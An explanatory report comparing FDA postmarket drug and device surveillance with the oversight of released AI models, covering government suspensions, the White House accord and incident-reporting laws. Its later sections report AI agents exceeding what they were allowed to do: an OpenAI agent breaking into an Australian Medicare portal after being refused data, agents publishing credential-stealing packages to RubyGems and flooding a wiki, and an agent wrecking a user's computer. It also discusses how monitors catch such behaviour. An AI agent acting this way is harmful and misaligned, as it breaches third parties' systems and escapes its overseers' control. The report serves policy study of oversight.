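The critics' main worry is that the government may have had other motives. It had been fighting with Anthropic since at least March, when the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called that designation "Orwellian," Tom's Hardware reported. In the spring, the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organizations, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a DeepLearning.AI article. On June 2, Anthropic announced it had added 150 organizations.

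None of this shows that the suspension was retaliation. The government could cite a specific report, and it lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be unlikely if it were set on punishing Anthropic. However, Londoño had warned about this danger ten days earlier, and the best way to dispel the suspicion would have been to publish the decision and the reasons for it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

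When the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of commitments to the government:

- Selected agencies get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with the tests.
- Anthropic quickly reports significant ways past its safeguards and lets the government test the repairs.
- The government sees Anthropic's reports on malicious users before publication.
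- Anthropic sets aside staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It works with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic doesn't describe these as conditions, and some of them continue what it was already doing, but the timing suggests that they helped end the suspension. If they were conditions, they were unusual, because a regulator would normally need a legal basis to demand a company's computing power.

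Anthropic pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a way past a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. It has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a method on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A method that only lets Fable 5 do what Haiku 4.5 can already do would score low on the first criterion.

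Such a scale would have been useful on June 12. But the companies writing it would benefit from lenient scores, and a government agency would have to adopt or revise it before it could count as a public standard.

### GPT-5.6 and the four tests of a fair procedure

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, eight days after Fable 5 came back. The company reportedly delayed the launch at the government's request. Forlini mentions no such request, only that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, and OpenAI could legally have refused. But the government had just taken a competitor's main product off the market, so launching anyway would have been risky.

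On the public record, the government did not do well in either case, judged by whether it had already published its standard, gave its reasons, worked to a deadline and offered an appeal.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None for when reported weaknesses justify a suspension | None for when a launch should wait |
| Reasons | Known mainly through Anthropic's account | No detailed public explanation |
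| Deadline | None announced; the controls lasted 18 days | None announced |
| Appeal | To a senior Commerce official, with very limited access to the courts | No formal decision to appeal against |

The US process for holding back AI models lacks rules like those the FDA follows when it puts a human trial on clinical hold. The FDA must explain its reasons to the sponsor in writing within 30 days, and it must reply within 30 days once the sponsor has answered all of its objections. It can still act immediately if volunteers are in danger. The US government could have treated Fable 5 the same way, by suspending it on June 12 and publishing at least a short explanation by the end of the month. The explanation could have left out how anyone got past the safeguards.

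The request to OpenAI, if there was one, was milder than a legal order because the company could refuse, but it is harder to hold anyone accountable for it. A legal order has a date, an author and usually a text, and a court may eventually review it. After an informal request, the government can say that the company made its own decision, and the company can say that it was only cooperating. If the government was wrong, the company and its customers bear the consequences, and officially the decision was the company's alone.

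Speed was the main strength of the government's approach. The government suspended Fable 5 three days after launch, when the European Commission would probably still have been reading the Model Report. It also reversed itself much faster than most regulators do. Companies can accept a fast and flexible government if they trust it, but the next developer to find a weakness in its own model can learn very little from either case about what will happen if it reports the problem.

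### The center that tests the models

Executive Order 14409 gives CAISI a small part in such reviews, though it is the obvious body to run them. The agencies in charge must consult its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among others, on the process as a whole. But the order does not include the Commerce Department among those the NSA director consults about designating models. CAISI does have relevant experience. It says that its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and that it convenes TRAINS, a task force of national security experts from across the government.

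The center's leadership has changed repeatedly. Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as director after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. Chris Fall replaced him in April and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has overseen the center since then.

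In June, in the same week that Anthropic released Fable 5, a directive halted CAISI's public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. Gizmodo's headline blamed the White House. CAISI had tested the disputed safeguards in the Fable 5 case, but without a CAISI report, the public had to rely on two words that Anthropic attributed to it.

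A current budget figure for the center doesn't seem to be readily available. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed it up to $10 million. The UK had started its own institute with £100 million. A June draft bill from the House Science Committee would require the Commerce Department to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days of enactment. A president would find it harder to close a center established by law, but the White House could still influence whom it hires and what it publishes unless the law protected its independence.

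On September 29, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. CAISI is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's role in much the same way as before.

Some of the center's work is public again. On October 28, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first test from a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Publishing a test helps other evaluators, but it is different from publishing a new model's results.

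### American tests before British ones

The US government has reportedly asked developers to let its agencies test new models before the UK's AISI does. The order's wording is consistent with that request, since it places the government's 30 days before the release to any other trusted partner. Axios found it unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and British officials did not respond to its questions.

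The US government has a plausible security reason to test first. A new model might find unknown flaws in American military or banking systems, and the government would want to repair them before anyone else, even an ally, learned about them. But testing one after the other takes time that developers may not want to give. If Heron's maker allows five weeks for outside tests and the US agencies use their full 30 days, AISI gets five days, which would make it much less likely to find the kind of behavior it discovered in Astra. The two governments could avoid most of this loss of testing time by testing at the same time and agreeing to tell each other immediately about flaws in real systems.

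The June directive would have created a bigger problem because it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, which on its face includes most of AISI's staff. A restriction meant to protect the public could therefore have excluded one of the few bodies able to check whether the danger was real.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a turn away from the June order and toward what Trump called "self-policing."

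Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't break into systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will do the same. An independent committee of the board will receive both sets of reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

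This design is sensible for a company that wants to control itself. The layers correspond to weaknesses that the Hugging Face incident exposed, especially in monitoring. But the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can presumably choose its own. It also doesn't define a result that would stop a release. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and Baker Botts' legal commentary *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

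On December 3, the companies met with the administration's AI task force and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By January 31, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet for a first review. These dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its word, at least if it names its auditor.

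A company that breaks its promise might still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards, the FTC could treat that as deception. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired a lenient auditor and truthfully reported a good result.

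## How drugs and medical devices are watched after sale

Trials before approval can't reveal every harm, so the FDA depends on postmarket surveillance, the collection and review of evidence about a product's safety after it goes on sale. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a drugmaker that fails to report side effects can lose the right to sell its product. An AI company that breaks the White House accord doesn't face this penalty.

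### What trials miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 users, and 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that none of them gets liver failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74 percent, so the trials will probably show no sign of the problem. The company would need about 30,000 subjects to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Once a million people have taken the drug, it will have caused about 100 cases of liver failure.

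Trials also miss harms that take a long time to develop. A six-month trial can't show that a drug causes cancer after five years. Many of the people who take a drug differ from those in its trials, which often exclude pregnant women and patients with several diseases. American doctors can also prescribe an approved drug "off-label," for a use the FDA hasn't approved, and there may be no trial of that use.

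The FDA accepts some uncertainty when it approves a drug and keeps looking for harms afterwards. If it required 30,000 subjects for every drug, patients would wait years longer for the drugs that work.

### Reports from companies, hospitals and patients

The oldest tool is the spontaneous report, in which someone who notices a harm tells the company or the FDA. Reporting is generally voluntary for doctors and patients but mandatory for companies, and for hospitals when a device is involved. The drug deadlines below come from eCFR's rule and its companion, *Other postmarketing reports*. The device deadlines come from RAPS's *Device Reporting Requirements for Manufacturers* and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply*.

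| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company | A serious harm that isn't on the drug's label | 15 calendar days |
| Drug company | Other harms | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year |
| Drug company | Certain defects in drugs already shipped, such as contamination | 3 working days |
| Device maker | A death, a serious injury or a reportable malfunction | 30 calendar days |
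| Device maker | An event that calls for urgent action to protect the public | 5 working days |
| Hospital | A death or serious injury involving a device | 10 working days |

A drug company has to report a harm even if it doesn't believe the drug caused it, and reporting doesn't count as admitting that the drug did. This rule is sensible because a company that could wait for proof before reporting would have a reason not to look for it.

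For years, reports about drugs went into a database called FAERS and reports about devices into another called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. It planned to move MAUDE into AEMS by the end of May, but UA.News' *In the US, 55% of summary medical device reports were filed late* still described the transition as under way in October. The reporting deadlines did not change.

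Faster publication doesn't fix the main weakness of such reports. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* notes that the database shows how many reports a drug has but not how many people took it, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the drug causes harm. It also cites an estimate that people report only about 10 percent of harms, and notes that reports increase after a drug has been in the news.

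Analysts partly get around this by comparing drugs with one another. If 2 percent of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5 percent for all other drugs, liver failure comes up four times as often as expected. That is a reason to investigate, though duplicate reports or a newspaper story could also produce the difference. Every quarter the FDA lists the potential risks it is looking into, and *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified* warns that a drug's appearance on the list doesn't mean the drug causes the harm.

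Manufacturers file more than 95 percent of adverse event reports for devices, according to RAPS, and many arrive late. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes a study of over 4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent of them on time and 9.1 percent more than six months after learning of the event. Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the number that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million, but this seems to include the 15.5 percent with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late.

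Some manufacturers may combine many events into one summary report. A study in October 2026 found that 55 percent of these summaries were late and 57 percent didn't identify any problem with the device or its use, according to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026). The database also undercounted the events by 11,902 because manufacturers filled in the forms incorrectly.

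Even a detailed report often doesn't show what went wrong. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found reports of at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025 involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. TruDi's maker had added AI to the system in 2021. Most of the reports alleged that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. They don't establish whether the AI was at fault, or whether the surgeons would have made the same mistakes without it.

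### Looking for harms in insurance records

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would search for harms without waiting for reports. After a pilot, the agency launched it in full in 2016 under the name Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient records. When the FDA has a question, it sends them a computer program, and they run it on their records and return the totals. Sentinel covers tens of millions of people, and the records show who took a drug and who didn't, so the FDA can calculate rates of harm.

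After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The older alternative, warfarin, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and had little reason to report it. In 2012 the FDA used the Sentinel pilot to compare new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran.

In 2014 the FDA published a larger study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients, which adjusted better for differences between those taking dabigatran and those taking warfarin. The dabigatran patients had fewer strokes and deaths but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines. Doctors choose who gets which drug, so such comparisons are always less certain than a randomized trial. Sentinel is also less useful for devices, because insurance claims generally don't record which model a patient received.

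### What the FDA can order and what it can only request

When the FDA finds a real problem, it has several options, and most of them require the company to do the work.

| Tool | Who has to act | The FDA's power |
|---|---|---|
| Study after approval | The company runs it and pays for it | Can require it for a serious risk |
| Restricted-use program | The company runs it; doctors, pharmacists and patients follow its rules | Can require it |
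| Label change | The company rewrites the label | Can order it for new safety information |
| Recall | The company removes or corrects the product | Can order it for devices but only request it for most drugs |
| Withdrawal of approval | The FDA itself | Must first offer the company a hearing |

The FDA can require a study of a drug only if it concludes that spontaneous reports and Sentinel won't be enough to answer a safety question. The drug usually stays on sale during the study. For a label change, the agency notifies the company, which has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label should stay as it is. If the FDA isn't convinced, it can order the change.

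A restricted-use program is formally called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS, though some REMS only require information for doctors or patients. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so doctors, pharmacies and patients must all enroll in its program, and a patient who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests to get the drug. These programs keep useful but dangerous drugs available, but they also burden patients. In December 2021, problems with a new website for the isotretinoin program left many people temporarily unable to get their medicine.

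The FDA can order a company to recall a device if the device would probably cause serious harm or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to warn users, then offers a hearing before it requires a recall. It can also order recalls of biological products such as vaccines, and of controlled substances such as opioids, if they are dangerous enough, but it can only ask companies to recall most other drugs.

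The FDA rarely needs to order a recall. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* counts 3,934 device recalls from 2020 to 2024 and objects that companies made all of them voluntarily. The objection is fair insofar as companies largely control the timing, but "voluntary" is a bit misleading because the FDA uses the word "recall" only for products that it considers illegal and would otherwise take legal action against. A drugmaker knows that if it refuses a recall request, the agency can warn the public and ask a court to seize the stock.

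Withdrawing a drug's approval is slower because of the hearing. The health secretary can immediately suspend the approval of a drug that is an "imminent hazard," as happened in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin, but the FDA can't do this on its own.

### Vioxx and a harm that looked ordinary

Merck's painkiller Vioxx won FDA approval in May 1999. It was supposed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers, and a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in November 2000, confirmed that it did. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, an older painkiller.

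The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck argued that naproxen was preventing them, but it would have had to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks, a much larger effect than trials had found for aspirin. FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but a new label with information about the risk didn't appear until April 2002. The FDA could not yet order label changes, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck.

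A Merck trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps settled the question. This time, the control group got a placebo. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck took Vioxx off the market worldwide on September 30, 2004, after more than 80 million people had used it. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

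Spontaneous reports are a poor way to find this kind of harm, because detecting it takes a comparison group. At the rates in the polyp trial, a million people on Vioxx would have about 15,000 of these events a year, compared with 7,800 without it. The 7,200 extra cases are far more than the 100 cases of liver failure in the earlier example, but each looks like an ordinary heart attack or stroke in an older person, so the doctor has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

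In 2007, partly in response to Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA the power to require studies and order label changes. If the agency had had those powers earlier, it could have changed the Vioxx label sooner and demanded a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart. It would still have had to decide what to do about an ambiguous result while that trial ran.

### Makena and the four years after a failed trial

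Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, apparently didn't work. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial in 463 women who had already had a premature baby. About 37 percent of those on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on placebo. The FDA accepted the lower rate of premature birth as a surrogate for healthier babies.

The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women and took until March 2019 to report. This time, 11.0 percent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo, and the babies were no healthier. The dispute over withdrawal then went as follows:

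- In October 2019, an FDA advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal.
- In October 2020, the FDA's drug center proposed to withdraw the approval, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing.
- In October 2022, the hearing took place, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.
- In March 2023, Covis, the company that by then owned Makena, offered to withdraw it voluntarily but wanted several months to wind down sales.
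- On April 6, 2023, the FDA withdrew the approval with immediate effect.

Most of the women in the second trial lived outside the United States, and they had a much lower risk of premature birth than those in the first. The company argued that the drug might therefore still help American women at high risk, who had no other approved treatment. The 9-to-7 vote suggests that experts found this hard to judge in 2019. But it took another three years to hold a hearing, during which the company kept selling injections that probably did nothing for the women who got them. Under the faster procedure that Congress created in 2022, a company has less to gain from contesting a withdrawal.

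### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Most of the recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of all the recalls, 43.4 percent came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

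Ren and colleagues (2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, half of them within 458 days of authorization. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes of 162 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 42 percent of them to software design, compared with 7 percent for 510(k) devices generally. A recall doesn't always remove a product from hospitals, because the company may only correct the software. The three studies draw on largely the same devices, so they don't independently confirm one another.

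Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no reported test of the device on data from patients (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They suggest that the FDA could require studies that follow new patients, or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies more data.

Ren and colleagues also found that companies had recalled a larger share of the devices without a clinical study (7.8 percent) than of those with one (2.6 percent). The evidence is much weaker after adjustment for other differences. Devices whose public records didn't say whether there had been a study were recalled at an estimated 1.39 times the rate of devices with one, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so their true rate could be lower.

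Other differences between devices could produce such a gap. In the same data, companies had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 percent of those that were only software. If half of the devices without a study included hardware, but only a tenth of those with a study did, the expected recall rates would be 7.1 percent without a study and 3.1 percent with one, even if the studies made no difference.

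Lee and colleagues adjusted for some differences, such as medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded, but no study of this kind can adjust for everything. A careful company might both run clinical studies and write better software. In that case, requiring a careless company to run a study wouldn't necessarily prevent its recalls, especially if the fault was an ordinary programming error.

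Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. Publicly traded companies made 53.2 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 91.8 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Their devices may also have more users, who find more faults, or the companies may be quicker to admit a problem. A device that nobody monitors will never be recalled. The FDA could still reasonably ask for better evidence before clearance, because hospitals need to know whether a device works, whether or not that evidence changes recall rates.

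### Changing a device without asking again

Devices, unlike most drugs, can change considerably after authorization. Normally, the maker of a cleared device must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI, which a company may want to retrain several times a year. In 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA may authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes specific changes in advance. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

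*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) describes what the FDA expects in a company's plan for changing a device: clear limits on what may change, tests for each type of change, and a link to monitoring of how the device performs in use. The company also has to assess the benefits and risks of the planned changes.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. Its plan might sort changes like this:

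| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model on more X-rays of adults | Run the tests in the plan, then release it |
| Accept images from two more brands of X-ray machine, named in the plan | Run the tests separately for each brand, then release it |
| Use the program on children | File a new submission |
| Look for pneumonia as well | File a new submission |
| Give a diagnosis without a radiologist | File a new submission |

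The last three would change what the program is for or whom it serves, and the FDA has never reviewed evidence about those uses. The company also can't loosen the plan without going back to the agency.

To test the retrained model, the plan might set aside 2,000 X-rays that the company may never use for training. The retrained model must find at least 92 percent of the collapsed lungs overall and at least 90 percent in each important group of patients, without raising more false alarms than the old version. If it fails, the old version stays in service.

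A model can also pass by chance. If one group contains only 50 collapsed lungs, a model whose true detection rate is 85 percent has about a 22 percent chance of reaching 90 percent on the test. A company that kept retraining and retesting on the same images would eventually pass by luck, so a good plan also limits the number of attempts or requires new images.

Testing each source of images separately can reveal large differences. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model for detecting cancer in images of thyroid cells. Its accuracy score was 0.978 out of 1 on images from a laboratory scanner, but 0.895 on smartphone photos of the same 100 slides. Training with varied colors raised the smartphone score to 0.960. A company whose plan included smartphones could release the improved model once it passed the agreed tests, but a company whose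 plan covered only scanner images would need a new submission to support smartphones, however good the new score was.

In either case, the company runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. The FDA can check the records when it inspects the company, but it doesn't review each update before release. The plan also covers only changes that the company makes. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients, the model may perform worse even though no one has changed it. Ardic and Dinc therefore want hospitals to test a device locally before they rely on it, and to decide in advance how large a drop in performance will make them act.

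## Oversight of AI models after release

A drugmaker usually learns of a side effect only if a doctor or patient reports it. The developer of a hosted AI model, which customers use over the internet, could learn much more because every request passes through computers it controls. In 2026, OpenAI missed serious problems for weeks even though it held the records.

After an AI model is released, someone has to detect problems, report them, reassess the model, and correct or withdraw it. The developer has most of the data for all four tasks, but the duties and powers to carry them out are less complete.

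| Task | Who has the data | Who has the duty | Who has the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer for hosted use; customers and victims for the effects | In the EU, developers of the most advanced models | Mostly the developer, which decides what to record and review |
| Report | Usually the developer | The developer, if the incident fits the legal definition | Regulators can seek penalties for a missing report |
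| Reassess | The developer | The developer, under the EU's Code or its own policy | The developer decides which changes matter; the European Commission can run its own tests |
| Correct or withdraw | The developer | Under the Code, the developer, once the risk is no longer acceptable | The developer for a hosted model; the Commission for the EU market; nobody for copies that others hold |

### What a developer can see

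The developer of a hosted model can record the model's inputs and outputs, the account behind each request, and the commands an agent sends to its tools. If Heron's developer learns in May of a new trick for getting past its filters, it can search April's records for accounts that used it. The developer can't see what customers do with the answers. A criminal might use Heron to find a flaw in a hospital's network and a competitor's model to write the program that exploits it, and neither company would see the whole plan.

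With agents, the customer has some of the evidence about an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the computer no longer worked. The developer might have had a record of the commands, but only the user had the computer. The paper therefore recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers and deployers (the companies that put a model to use) should keep for investigators. It focuses particularly on an agent's written reasoning, which can help identify why the agent did something harmful.

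Privacy protections also limit what developers can see. Some business customers, for example, have contracts under which the developer stores none of their prompts or answers, and a hospital has good reason to want one. Automatic filters can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't search past conversations for a trick it learns about later. Other customers reach the model through a cloud company and control the logs themselves. Developers can partly get around these limits with software that groups conversations by topic and shows analysts only summaries, such as Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024. Such software helps developers learn what large numbers of people do with a model, but it is less suited to finding one careful attacker.

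Even complete records are hard to search. Suppose Heron handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are attempts to break into a network. A monitor that catches 99 percent of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else would raise about 100,000 alarms a day, of which 99 would be real. The company would need a second check on each alarm before a person reviewed it, and that check would also miss some real attempts.

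OpenAI also missed incidents in its own training and testing, where there was no customer privacy to protect. After the Hugging Face attack, the company began searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors and costing more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By October, it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable breach of an Australian government website, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Searching old records can only find intrusions that have already happened. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

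### What outsiders can find

Outsiders can sometimes find what a developer hasn't disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Somebody had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged the episode. Its leadership had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

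The researchers were lucky that the agents had left thousands of public traces on an almost unused website, because a few edits to a busy site would have been much harder to notice. Victims have better records of their own systems, but they may not check them, and they can't always tell from an intruder's traffic which model produced it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the breach of a government health portal might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

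### Sharing usage and incident data with regulators

One reason to give regulators some of this data is that testing has limits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. The theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, but it is a good reason to plan for them.

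The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes several changes to California's law, beyond the quarterly risk reports it recommends:

- Developers would report near misses as well as actual harm.
- They would tell the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level they had last reported.
- They would keep the evidence of an incident for five years.
- The state could send confidential warnings to other developers with the same weakness, and publish anonymized findings.

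The warnings may be the most useful of these. If one company's agents find a way out of a test environment, its competitors may have the same vulnerability, and California's current law doesn't let officials warn them.

A company that reports an incident gives its regulator evidence against it, so companies have a reason not to look hard for incidents. Under the EU's Code, reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. LawAI suggests going further with a "safe harbor" like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions if they report incidents. Such protection should probably cover only prompt reports, because a company that knew about an incident for a month without reporting it deserves to be punished for the delay, whatever caused the incident.

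Regulators could send companies a query and get back only totals, as with the FDA's Sentinel system, so they wouldn't need to see the conversations themselves. For example, a regulator might ask five developers how many accounts tried to attack a hospital last month and how many got past the filters. If four reported between 30 and 900 such accounts and the fifth reported none, the fifth would probably be the most worrying, because it may not be looking for these attacks. The regulator would also need to know how many people used each model and how each company counted. No AI regulator appears to have such a system yet.

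### Which incidents developers must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report "serious incidents," but its definition was an awkward fit from the start. Legislators wrote it for AI products with a specific purpose and then reused it for general-purpose models. Lawyers generally understand the "property" in it as physical property, so a break-in that only exposes data may not count. The European Commission's guidelines therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches, and so does the Code. LawAI finds this reading persuasive but points out that neither text binds a court. (Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems.)

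The deadlines in the Code depend on the harm. They range from 2 to 15 days, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), and the European Commission's text sets out the steps in between.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
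| EU Code | The same, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
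| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but a short deadline doesn't help if the law's definition of an incident is too narrow. Three of California's four categories require physical harm or a catastrophe. The fourth requires the developer to judge whether an act of deception has materially increased catastrophic risk, which LawAI thinks no developer can do with confidence. LawAI would rather the law list events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or attacking another system on its own, whether or not harm follows.

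In all these rules, the reporting period starts when the company learns of the incident or concludes that one has occurred. A company that checks its records once a year could report a break-in eleven months later and still meet a 72-hour deadline. LawAI would therefore also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

The rules also differ in what developers must report. A California report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The Code requires the developer to describe the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

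OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it didn't report an incident in May in which its agents flooded the software library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some built to steal users' credentials. The Next Web noted that the posts on the German wiki don't clearly fit the Code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. The agents' behavior was alarming in all three cases, so whether OpenAI reported each one seems to have depended at least partly on how it interpreted a vague definition.

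### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. When the portal denied it some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

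Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament:

- On June 18 (early June 19 in Australia), the agent broke into the portal.
- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public.
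- On September 11, the agency's staff noticed the email in a daily check.
- On September 15, they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
- On September 19, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

The flaw thus stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI had documented it. Anyone else who found it could have used it.

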